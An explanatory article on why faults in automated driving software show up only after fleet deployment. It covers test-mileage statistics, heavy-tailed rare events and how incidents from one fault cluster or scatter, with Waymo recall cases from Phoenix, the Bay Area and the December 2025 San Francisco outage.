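# Detecting faults in automated driving software that appear only after deployment

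## Why some driving software faults appear only on public roads

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving within set conditions, with no human driver supervising. The most familiar example is the robotaxi, a driverless taxi that passengers book by phone. The largest American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller services. Cars in one fleet normally run the same driving software, which the operator updates repeatedly. Developers test each version heavily before release, but some faults still appear for the first time in ordinary traffic, mainly because a fleet drives enough miles to meet situations too rare to come up in testing.

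### How the software drives, and how a new version reaches the fleet

Driving software usually turns sensor data into steering and braking through a chain of modules, which Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Perception combines data from cameras and lidar (a laser that measures distance), localisation works out the car's exact position, planning picks a short path towards the next point on the route, and control converts that path into speed and steering commands. Many designs add a prediction step, which estimates where other road users will be a few seconds later. The chain runs hundreds or thousands of times in a single driving scenario, and every output changes what the sensors pick up next, so it is hard to trace a bad manoeuvre back to its cause.

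Some developers replace the chain with an end-to-end system made entirely of machine-learning models, which is even harder for engineers to inspect. Waymo's design falls between the two. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company has merged many small modules into a few large models and added an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. In all of these designs, much of the car's behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, so there is often no faulty line of code that engineers could have found and corrected before deployment.

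A new version of the software goes through tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a safety driver on board. The better simulators are "closed-loop", meaning that the simulated traffic reacts to what the car does, whereas a replay of recorded traffic does not. After these tests, the operator sends the new version to the fleet over the air. Driving in service then supplies material for the next version. Waymo, for example, uses an automated "critic", an AI model that reviews the millions of road miles its cars drive each week and picks out undesirable behaviour for engineers to examine.

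When a serious problem turns up, the operator can impose an operating restriction, which limits where, when or in what weather the cars may drive without a human driver. If the problem amounts to a safety defect, the operator files a safety recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. Recalled cars seldom go to a workshop. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026. Waymo had completed the software update for the traffic-control problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed. It had no remedy yet for the freeway problem and had stopped driving on US freeways in the meantime.

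### Fault, trigger and incident

A fault is a flaw in the software's design, code or trained model, present in every vehicle that runs that version. A trigger is a road situation in which the fault can produce wrong behaviour. An incident is a resulting collision, dangerous manoeuvre or traffic violation in the field, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

An earlier Waymo recall shows how a fault, a trigger and an incident are related. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo stated that its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Those weaknesses are the fault, which was present in every affected car at all times. The trigger is the construction zone, in certain circumstances, and the incident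 is a car driving into it. On a street without roadworks, the same car drives normally, and no inspection of the vehicle would reveal the fault.

Engineers often use "fault" more narrowly. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the safety method behind a BMW system for motorway traffic jams, explains that the industry standard ISO 26262 covers hardware and software that deviate from their specification. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers "functional insufficiencies", where perception or decision-making is not good enough for the situation even though nothing has broken. In the paper's example, if nobody wrote a requirement about potholes, an ISO 26262 analysis finds no malfunction when the car hits one at full speed. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy but much less for detection in the field, because either kind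 of flaw is present in the whole fleet before something triggers it, so "fault" here covers both.

Brake components, unlike software, wear out at a rate that depends on each car's age, mileage and use, so they fail vehicle by vehicle, and a mechanic who examines one car learns mainly about that car. Waymo identified the vehicles affected by its July recall by checking which software each one ran and whether the vehicle could drive without a human. Its November recalls covered its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A single incident in Phoenix may therefore be evidence about a car in Atlanta that has never made an error.

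### What a clean test proves

A fault that causes one incident per 10 million miles on average would cause an expected 0.1 incidents in a 1-million-mile test drive. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance that the test exposes the fault is only 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have an incident from the same fault every two and a half weeks on average, and the chance of at least one within ten weeks is about 98%.

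| One incident per | Chance that a 1-million-mile test exposes the fault | Average wait in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | over 99.9% | about 4 hours |
| 1 million miles | 63% | under 2 days |
| 10 million miles | 9.5% | 2.5 weeks |
| 100 million miles | 1% | about 6 months |

Testing of this size removes the faults in the top row but leaves most of those in the bottom two. If a developer drives n miles without an incident, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the incident rate at roughly 3/n per mile. For a true rate of r incidents per mile, the chance of driving n miles without an incident is (1 − r)^n, which is very nearly e^(−rn) when r is small. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so r is about 3/n.

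A million miles without the fault is therefore consistent with a rate as high as three per million miles, thirty times the rate of the fault in the example. Ruling out a rate of one per 10 million miles takes 30 million miles without the fault. The fleet above drives that far in seven and a half weeks, whereas a hundred test cars each driving 1,000 miles a week would need nearly six years.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in the limit means that if the true failure rate were above it, a test with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, an estimate of the rate from before the test, and when the test has no failures, the result depends heavily on which prior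 the analyst chooses.

The calculation also assumes that the software and its surroundings stay the same, but an update or a new city can alter the incident rate. Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it. If an operator replaced the software weekly and counted only miles on the current version, even 4 million miles in a week without an incident would rule out only rates above one incident per 1.3 million miles. This is the most pessimistic way to count, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, but the miles of ten versions cannot simply be added together either.

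The test mileage needed becomes impractical for the worst outcomes. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on injuries and deaths. Zhao and colleagues mention one death per 10 billion miles as a level that automated cars might eventually reach. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 30 billion miles without a death, or about 144 years at 4 million miles a week.

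Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety by driving alone the "approval trap", and propose measuring components separately instead. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. A thousand recorded pedestrian encounters, in which the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively, are enough to estimate that the two-of-three rule fails about once in 90,000 encounters. Testing the complete car to the same level would take about 100,000 faultless stops. The estimate assumes that the sensors fail independently, and the method only works if someone has already listed pedestrian encounters as a hazard.

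Simulation can miss these faults too. Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles, far more than it would need to expose a fault that occurs once per 10 million miles if the simulation included the trigger as often as the real world does and reproduced it faithfully. Waymo argues that closed-loop simulation turns up rare events before its cars encounter them on the road. That is surely true of variations on situations that engineers already know about, but Koopman (2018) argues in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that simulation and closed-course testing cover only the things you have thought of.

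Road tests do not have that limitation, but they are small, and a safety driver may take over before a mistake becomes an incident. Personal impressions are even weaker evidence. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes five nearly flawless robotaxi rides in San Francisco, but points out that even a hundred such rides would reveal very little, because human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. Only large-scale driverless service produces enough data to reveal such rare failures.

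### Many faults, each of them rare

Rare faults are a problem mainly because software tends to contain a great many of them. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites Edward Adams's classic study of large IBM software systems. Over 60% of the faults Adams examined were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of normal operation.

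A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of use barely matters to the owner of one machine, but it becomes visible across many machines. If those are years of one car's service, a fleet of 4,488 cars accumulates them in about 13 months. A fault that causes a failure every five years produces as many failures as a thousand 5,000-year faults combined. Adams therefore concluded that most of the benefit of repair comes from the few frequent faults, which users find early. Adams added that fixes introduce new errors, so for code that has been in use for a long time, the typical user does better to wait and repair what actually goes wrong.

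Applied to driving, this means that testing removes the frequent faults first and each further test mile finds fewer. The faults that remain at release are mostly rare, and the developer will learn of them from public roads. The parallel is imperfect because the 60% figure describes conventional IBM code, and machine-learned driving software may have a different mix of faults. Adams also counted failures without weighing harm. Waiting for a fault to appear is sensible when it would cause a computer problem, but much harder to defend when it may harm a pedestrian, so the time between the first incident and the repair matters much more for driving software.

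Koopman's heavy-tail argument concerns how unsafe events on the road are distributed. A distribution has a heavy tail when very many kinds of event, each extremely rare, together make up a large share of the total. The 2018 slides compare two hypothetical cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. A billion test miles reveal every kind about ten times, so engineers may be able to fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once per 100 billion miles. A billion test miles still produce about a thousand surprises, but nearly all are different, so engineers see only 1% of the kinds. Even if they fix all of those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles. In a companion note, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned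 that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by test driving and fixing each failure found.

Ordinary things can combine into rare situations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may lack this combination. Since ordinary things combine in practically endless ways, Koopman expects that new surprises will never stop appearing.

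It is still unclear how heavy the tail is. The 100,000 kinds are an assumption made for the example, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Retraining on one odd lane closure may also improve a car's handling of others, in which case a billion miles would achieve more than they do in the second world. But retraining sometimes fails to fix even the problem it targets, as when Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update. Cars can also have a good overall record despite a heavy tail. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The heavy-tail argument is about the problems that remain after the common ones are fixed, and the evidence from recalls on those problems fits it fairly well.

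### The largest fleets in late 2026

The 4 million miles a week in the examples is close to Waymo's actual figure. El Español reports that by the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were adding about 50 million each quarter, or a little under 4 million a week. That count covers five cities, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was offering driverless rides in 13 metropolitan areas by September, so the true total is probably higher. Trips without passengers add to exposure, the number of chances a fleet has had for an incident, just as paid rides do. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

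Tesla has driven far fewer autonomous miles than Waymo. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* puts Tesla's robotaxi fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, based on a tracker that uses crowd-sourced and public data. Tesla reports just over 10 million autonomous miles, but did not make clear whether that includes miles with a human supervisor or road testing from before paid rides began. Waymo drives that distance in under three weeks. Tesla's software could easily have a fault that causes one incident per 10 million miles but has not yet caused any.

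Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). If mileage grows in step, a fault that would now cause an incident about every two and a half weeks would cause one about every four days, with no change in the software.

Incidents from one fault deviate from such averages, however. Sometimes several occur within minutes, hours or a few days because many cars encounter the trigger at about the same time. Otherwise they occur weeks or months apart, in places that seem unrelated.

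## What makes incidents from one fault arrive together or apart

The average number of incidents a fault causes each week depends on how far the fleet drives, how often it meets the trigger and how often the software then goes wrong. The average doesn't show whether those incidents arrive together or apart, which depends on how much one incident raises the chance of another at about the same time.

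### Three factors behind the average

For a fault with one kind of trigger, the average is a product:

incidents per week = miles driven per week × trigger encounters per mile × probability of wrong behaviour per encounter

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, meets the trigger once every 80,000 miles and mishandles it once in a hundred encounters has 50 encounters and, on average, half an incident a week. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) takes the calculation as far as injuries (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of ISO 21448). It multiplies four probabilities: that the trigger is present, that the system then behaves dangerously, that somebody is in a position to get hurt, and that somebody does get hurt. The fleet calculation leaves out the last two because an incident need not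 harm anybody. If a fault has several triggers, the product is calculated for each trigger and the results are added.

Mileage has grown fast enough to outweigh improvements in the software. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US autonomous vehicles had about 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, while their mileage grew about 3.3-fold. The total number of incidents therefore nearly doubled. These estimates are rough and cover all causes, not one fault.

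Encounters per mile depend on where, when and in what weather the cars drive. A fleet that moves onto freeways starts to encounter closed ramps, and one that moves north starts to encounter snow. The software also affects what the cars encounter. Putze and colleagues point out that a preference for highway routes makes it more likely that a truck is driving ahead, so a change in route planning can raise the incident rate of an unrelated fault.

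Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, treats a fleet's accident rate as an average over operating conditions, weighted by the share of miles in each. Suppose a fault causes 0.05 incidents per million miles in dry weather and 2 in heavy rain, and 5% of miles are in heavy rain. The overall rate is about 0.15 per million miles. If the fleet expands into a wetter city and the share of miles in heavy rain doubles, the rate rises to about 0.25, although the cars drive no worse in either kind of weather. Popov's figures are also invented, because the US, UK and German accident databases Popov analysed lack the necessary detail.

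Conditions also tend to occur together. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes, in discussing ISO 21448, that triggers are generally not independent of the driving situation. Suppose a car meets dark traffic lights once per 10,000 miles and drives 2% of its miles in heavy rain. If the two were unrelated, it would meet both together once every 500,000 miles. But if storms cause half of all power cuts, it would meet both once every 20,000 miles, 25 times as often.

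The probability of wrong behaviour depends partly on the surroundings. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that has to brake for a hazard. The car may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it, and some overlooked hazards disappear without harm, for instance when the car in front speeds up again. A new software release can also abruptly change the probability of wrong behaviour in every car at once.

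### Two fleets with the same average

The simplest assumption is that incidents occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. They then form a Poisson process, in which the chance of exactly k incidents in a week is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the weekly average. A fleet that averages 0.5 incidents a week would have none in about 61% of weeks, one in 30% and two or more in 9%. It would therefore have two or more incidents in the same week four or five times a year by chance alone.

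A Poisson process is a good approximation when there are very many opportunities for an incident, each with a small, independent chance of producing one. ISO 21448 uses it in an example of how much driving is enough to show that a dangerous behaviour is rare, and its formula reduces to the rule of three at 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that miles may not be independent, but consider the assumption acceptable in many practical scenarios.

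Two fleets can average the same number of incidents a week even if one fleet's incidents arrive together and the other's arrive apart. Suppose Fleet A meets a shared trigger, such as a closed ramp on a busy route, in one week out of ten. In that week, ten of its cars encounter the closure, and each fails with probability 0.5, for an average of five incidents. Fleet B has 50 separate encounters every week, each of which ends in failure with probability 0.01. Both fleets average 0.5 incidents a week (0.1 × 5 for Fleet A and 50 × 0.01 for Fleet B).

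The two fleets differ in the variance of their weekly counts, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In a Poisson process the variance equals the mean, so the variance-to-mean ratio is 1. Fleet B's variance is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.495, which gives a ratio of 0.99.

Fleet A's variance has two parts. In a week with a closure, the number of failures among the ten cars has a variance of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. A tenth of weeks have a closure, so this part contributes 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. The other part comes from the difference between weeks. The expected number of failures is 5 in a week with a closure and 0 in any other week, and the overall mean is 0.5, so this part contributes 0.1 × 4.5² + 0.9 × 0.5² = 2.25. The total variance is 2.5, and the ratio of variance to mean is 5.

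| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Average incidents per week | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance-to-mean ratio | 5 | 0.99 |
| Weeks with no incident | 90% | 61% |
| Weeks with exactly one | 0.1% | 31% |
| Weeks with two or more | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| Weeks with five or more | 6.2% | 0.01% |

Weeks with two or more incidents are about equally common in both fleets, so an analyst who counted only those weeks could not tell the fleets apart. But Fleet A almost never has a week with just one incident, and Fleet B almost never has a week with many.

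A quiet period is also weaker evidence that the fault is absent in Fleet A than in Fleet B. The chance of ten consecutive weeks without an incident is about 35% for Fleet A and under 1% for Fleet B. Ruling out the fault at 95% confidence would take six weeks without an incident for Fleet B and 29 for Fleet A. An operator who applied the rule of three to Fleet A's mileage would declare the fault absent more than five months too early.

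If shared triggers arrive independently, the variance-to-mean ratio is 1 + (n − 1)p, where n is the number of cars that meet each trigger and p is the probability that each car fails. The term (n − 1)p is the expected number of other cars that fail alongside any car that does. With ten cars and p = 0.5, the formula gives 5.5. Fleet A's ratio is slightly lower because it never meets two closures in one week. With ten cars and p = 0.01, the ratio is only 1.09, so a shared trigger does not produce a burst unless the software is quite likely to mishandle it.

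In the formula, adding cars in the same city increases n, which makes bursts larger, while expanding to new cities mostly adds new triggers, which makes bursts more frequent but not larger.

The ratio depends on the length of the time window used for counting. If Fleet A's cars fail one after another over an evening, weekly counts show a sharp peak, but minute-by-minute counts are almost entirely zeros and ones, and their ratio is close to 1. Estimating the ratio also requires a long record. In the 35% of cases where Fleet A has no incident for ten weeks, the mean is zero and the ratio is undefined.

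### Why one failure makes another more likely

Most classical models of software reliability assume that a program's failures are independent. *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi, 2000) instead uses a Markov chain, in which the outcome of each run depends on that of the previous run. If failure is more likely after a failure than after a success, failures cluster and the gaps between them vary more. Estimates that assume independence are then too optimistic.

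Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009), in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, measured the effect in real programs. They ran 152 tests on an old version of Indent, a tool that formats program code, and 27 failed. In the developers' original order, the probability of failure was 0.41 after a failed test and 0.13 after a successful one. When they shuffled the tests into 30 random orders, every test had the same outcome as before, but the statistical evidence of clustering disappeared. The clustering had come from the order of the inputs, because developers tend to put similar tests next to each other. These were test suites rather than everyday use, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to driving, but the same cause applies there.

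*The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) explains why similar inputs fail together. Bishop examined 30 known faults in two versions of a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. Each fault affected a connected region of the possible inputs rather than isolated points. When Bishop fed the programs unrelated random inputs, failures came at a constant rate. When the inputs changed in small steps, as temperatures and pressures do in a real plant, the chance of failure was highest just after a failure and then fell as the inputs moved away from the faulty region.

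Bishop also drew two conclusions that matter for a fleet. If the program normally operates near the edge of a faulty region, a small shift in conditions can change the failure rate sharply. When conditions change faster, the program enters faulty regions more often but also leaves them sooner. Bishop acknowledged that the application was fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones found during development, which may not resemble those left in finished software.

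A car's inputs also change gradually from one camera frame to the next. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues observe in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* that a controlled system can usually tolerate a short run of wrong outputs, so overlooking a traffic cone in one frame seldom matters. But software that overlooks the cone in one frame will probably overlook it in the next, and after enough misses the car drives into the closed lane.

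The same kind of correlation can mislead safety assessors. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with an overall probability of failure, x, and a probability, c, that a failure is followed directly by another. The probability of a failure after a success is then (1 − c)x / (1 − x). If a system fails in 1% of situations and failures are independent, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is about 1 in 23,000. At the same failure rate, if c is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average, the chance is 36%. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic".

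In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) apply the method to autonomous vehicles, which may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change. They find that in some cases a record with a few failures justifies more confidence than a record with no failures, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

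These studies concern one program that runs many times in succession. In a fleet, many copies of the program run side by side, and two cars that pass the same junction ten minutes apart receive nearly the same inputs. The cars also share the same design, which engineers normally try to avoid in safety equipment. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, gives the example of the 2003 North American power blackout, where the backup systems had the same design as the primary ones and failed in the same way. A second robotaxi does not protect against a fault in the first, and if it is following close behind, it will probably make the same mistake.

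### How a burst starts

A physical obstacle that stays in place produces the most concentrated bursts. If six of a fleet's cars reach a closed ramp every hour and each fails with probability 0.5, the fleet averages three incidents an hour. An eight-hour closure would then produce about 24 incidents in one place, unless the operator diverts the cars. A power cut that darkens the traffic lights across a district has the same effect over a wider area. Cars that stop because of the fault can make matters worse by blocking the road for those behind them.

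A faulty release spreads its incidents over more places. Suppose the fleet with 50 encounters a week receives an update that raises the probability of wrong behaviour from 0.01 to 0.2. Incidents go from one every two weeks to ten a week, but they occur wherever the cars happen to meet the trigger, perhaps in ten different places. After the update, incidents are more frequent but still nearly independent of one another, so the variance-to-mean ratio within that period stays near 1. Over ten weeks, eight before the update and two after, the expected ratio is about 7. A high ratio therefore shows that incidents bunch in time, but the bunching may come from a change in the software rather than from a shared place.

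The third way is the failure of a shared service, such as the mobile network, a map server or the remote staff who advise cars in unclear situations. Suppose 500 cars each need such advice once every four hours. A two-hour outage leaves about 250 requests unanswered, and if the software reacts dangerously to 4% of them, ten incidents follow. Before the outage, the same fault may have caused none, because the staff always answered.

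### How incidents end up scattered

Some faults appear only under an unusual combination of conditions, like Koopman's road worker holding a stop sign. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds driving simulations from dashcam videos, uses work zones as its example because a single one may contain cones and arrow boards, a lane closure that contradicts the car's map, and a worker who directs traffic by hand. Suppose a fleet passes 5,000 work zones a week, and one in 10,000 has the combination that triggers the fault. Even if the software fails every time, the fleet has one incident every two weeks on average.

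A low probability of failure in a common situation produces the same average, as Fleet B shows, but the fault is harder to reproduce. If engineers recreate a rare combination exactly, the car will fail again, but if they recreate one of Fleet B's incidents and run it 20 times, they have only an 18% chance of seeing a failure. They may wrongly conclude that the incident was a fluke or that an update has already fixed the fault.

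Incidents from one fault can also look unrelated because the same weakness has different results in different settings. If the software gives too little weight to temporary instructions, one car may drive past a flagger, another may enter a coned-off lane and a third may stop in a junction where a police officer is waving it on. An operator might file these as a traffic violation, a construction problem and an obstruction. If a fault causes one incident every two weeks and the incidents fall evenly into five categories, each category receives one every ten weeks.

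A fault is also harder to notice when its incidents are spread across many cities. If Waymo's 13 metropolitan areas together averaged 0.5 incidents a week, each area would have about one every six months. A city official who saw only local incidents would have little reason to connect them.

### Where the two patterns overlap

One fault can produce both bursts and scattered incidents, so these are patterns in the data, not two kinds of fault. Suppose the same fault causes Fleet B's occasional errors at small lane closures and Fleet A's bursts when a major ramp closes. If the two sources are independent, their means and variances add, giving an average of one incident a week with a variance of about 3. The variance-to-mean ratio of about 3 combines both sources and describes neither well.

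Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill studied test failures in an aerospace program with five known faults. Failures in the first 10,000 tests, which were random, appeared independent of one another. Another 3,555 tests, which researchers had added to exercise particular parts of the code, produced long unbroken runs of failures, probably because many of those tests triggered the same faults.

Incidents from one fault can also change from scattered to clustered as the fleet grows. If only one car in a small fleet uses a ramp that closes every ten weeks, and it fails at half the closures, the operator sees one incident every 20 weeks on average. With ten times as many cars on the same route, the same software and closures produce Fleet A's bursts. Scattered incidents in a small fleet are therefore weak evidence that the fault's incidents will stay scattered in a large one.

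Incidents that happen at the same time may have different causes. Putze and colleagues give the example of a truck with sheets of ice on its load. A car may follow the truck too closely because it cannot properly perceive the load, or it may swerve dangerously when the ice falls off. The first is a weakness in perception and the second is a weakness in planning, so repairing one does not fix the other. A storm or a power cut could expose many such weaknesses on the same evening.

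Chance alone produces some apparent bursts. A fault that causes an average of 0.5 independent incidents a week will cause three or more in one week about once every 70 weeks. An operator who tracks 50 unrelated faults of this kind should expect such a burst roughly every ten days.

Several small faults can also produce the same pattern of incidents as one fault whose incidents are scattered over time. The combined events of independent Poisson processes form another Poisson process, so five faults that each cause 0.1 incidents a week produce the same distribution of weekly counts, with the same variance-to-mean ratio, as one fault that causes 0.5. If there is one fault, a correct fix ends the incidents, but if there are five, fixing one lowers the average only from 0.5 to 0.4 a week, a change that could take years to show up in the counts.

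## The field record of bursts and scattered incidents

Both bursts and scattered incidents have occurred in deployed fleets, and the best public evidence of them is in recall filings. Each filing, called a Part 573 report, describes the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Waymo has filed several since early 2024, most of which give the exact dates of events. Waymo writes the reports itself and lists only incidents it has traced to the fault, so the true counts may be higher.

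Two internal bodies at Waymo make most of the decisions. The Field Safety Committee reviews events from the road and can restrict driving or order an urgent software update. The Safety Board decides whether to issue a recall, often after the cars already have new software, so the recall date is a poor guide to when Waymo acted. A more useful measure is the time from the first known incident to the first operating restriction or, if there was none, to the first corrected software.

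### Two collisions with one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared center turn lane. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle pointed to one side, so it moved at a constant angle and took up part of the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car came up behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

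The software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a persistent mismatch between the directions the two vehicles were facing. Both contacts happened at low relative speed and caused minor damage, and neither Waymo car had passengers.

Waymo had driven a little over 10 million driverless miles by the time of the recall, so two collisions amount to roughly one per 5 million miles. Even if all 444 cars covered by the recall had been driving at 20 mph, they would have travelled only about 1,500 miles in ten minutes. If such collisions happened independently at that rate, the chance of a second one in that time would have been about 1 in 3,400. The shared trigger is a far better explanation than coincidence. A moving obstacle can also cause a burst, because other cars can catch up with it.

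Waymo appears to have noticed first, since it informed the police that day and NHTSA four days later. Neither account mentions an operating restriction. Waymo began sending out corrected software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January. In February 2024, after several discussions with NHTSA, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, even though Waymo considered this towing arrangement "exceptionally rare". Waymo attributed the decision to the "unique characteristics of these collisions" without listing them, but it probably meant that two cars had hit the same object within minutes.

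### Closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo based its 2026 work-zone recall on incidents from three days. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five cars did the same. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off an adjacent lane and entered lanes with active construction.

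These 13 incidents are strongly clustered. From 11 April to 18 May there were on average 0.34 incidents per day, and the daily counts have a variance-to-mean ratio of about 5.5, compared with 1 for independent incidents. The ratio is rough because restrictions kept cars off the freeways for part of the period, and because Waymo also mentions "other events" in its NHTSA filing but does not count them. Waymo did not state whether the five cars in Phoenix used the same ramp or how far apart in time they were.

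The chronology lists no action between 11 and 19 April. The Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings on 20 April, the day after five cars entered a closed zone, and then restricted freeway driving. The first restriction therefore came at least nine days after the first incident but probably soon after the first burst. In May, the committee met the day after the seven incidents and restricted freeway driving again.

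The April restriction lasted until Waymo improved its cars' awareness of freeway closures and their response to them. Those measures presumably helped with planned closures, but they would have done less for a car that left an open lane, as happened in May. Waymo suggested that the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. If so, a car might have moved away from a hazard and into the coned-off lane. The two bursts may therefore come from different weaknesses, although they look alike and one recall covers both.

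It is unclear how Waymo learned of the incidents, but at least some had witnesses. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a ride in May from San Mateo to San Francisco in which the car sped up through a construction zone and police chased it. CBS News does not tie the ride to 18 May.

Waymo's first version of the filing, dated 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, 66 days after the first incident, and had finished by 29 June. The new software recognised freeway work zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone. But closed-lane incidents resumed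 in the autumn, and California then barred Waymo from its freeways.

### Mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

In a mass stoppage, many cars stop within a short time and stay where they are because something they all depend on has failed or become overloaded. As in a burst, one event affects many identical cars at once. But while cars that drive into a work zone have misjudged the road, cars in a mass stoppage may judge it correctly and stop anyway, because they are designed to stop when they have no answer from a person or no connection to a server. The weakness is in that design or in how the operator runs the shared service.

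A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) puts the start at about 1:09 p.m. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the outage produced a concentrated spike in confirmation requests. The resulting backlog delayed responses, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

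A small increase in demand can suddenly turn short delays in a queue like this into long ones, and a smaller outage gives little warning of it. If the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute, they keep up when nine arrive each minute. If 12 arrive each minute, the queue grows by two a minute, and after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the newest has to wait 12 minutes. Waymo acknowledged that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages, and said it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

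Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, or about 1.9 per car. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, probably counted stops as vehicles when it referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, since that would be nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area.

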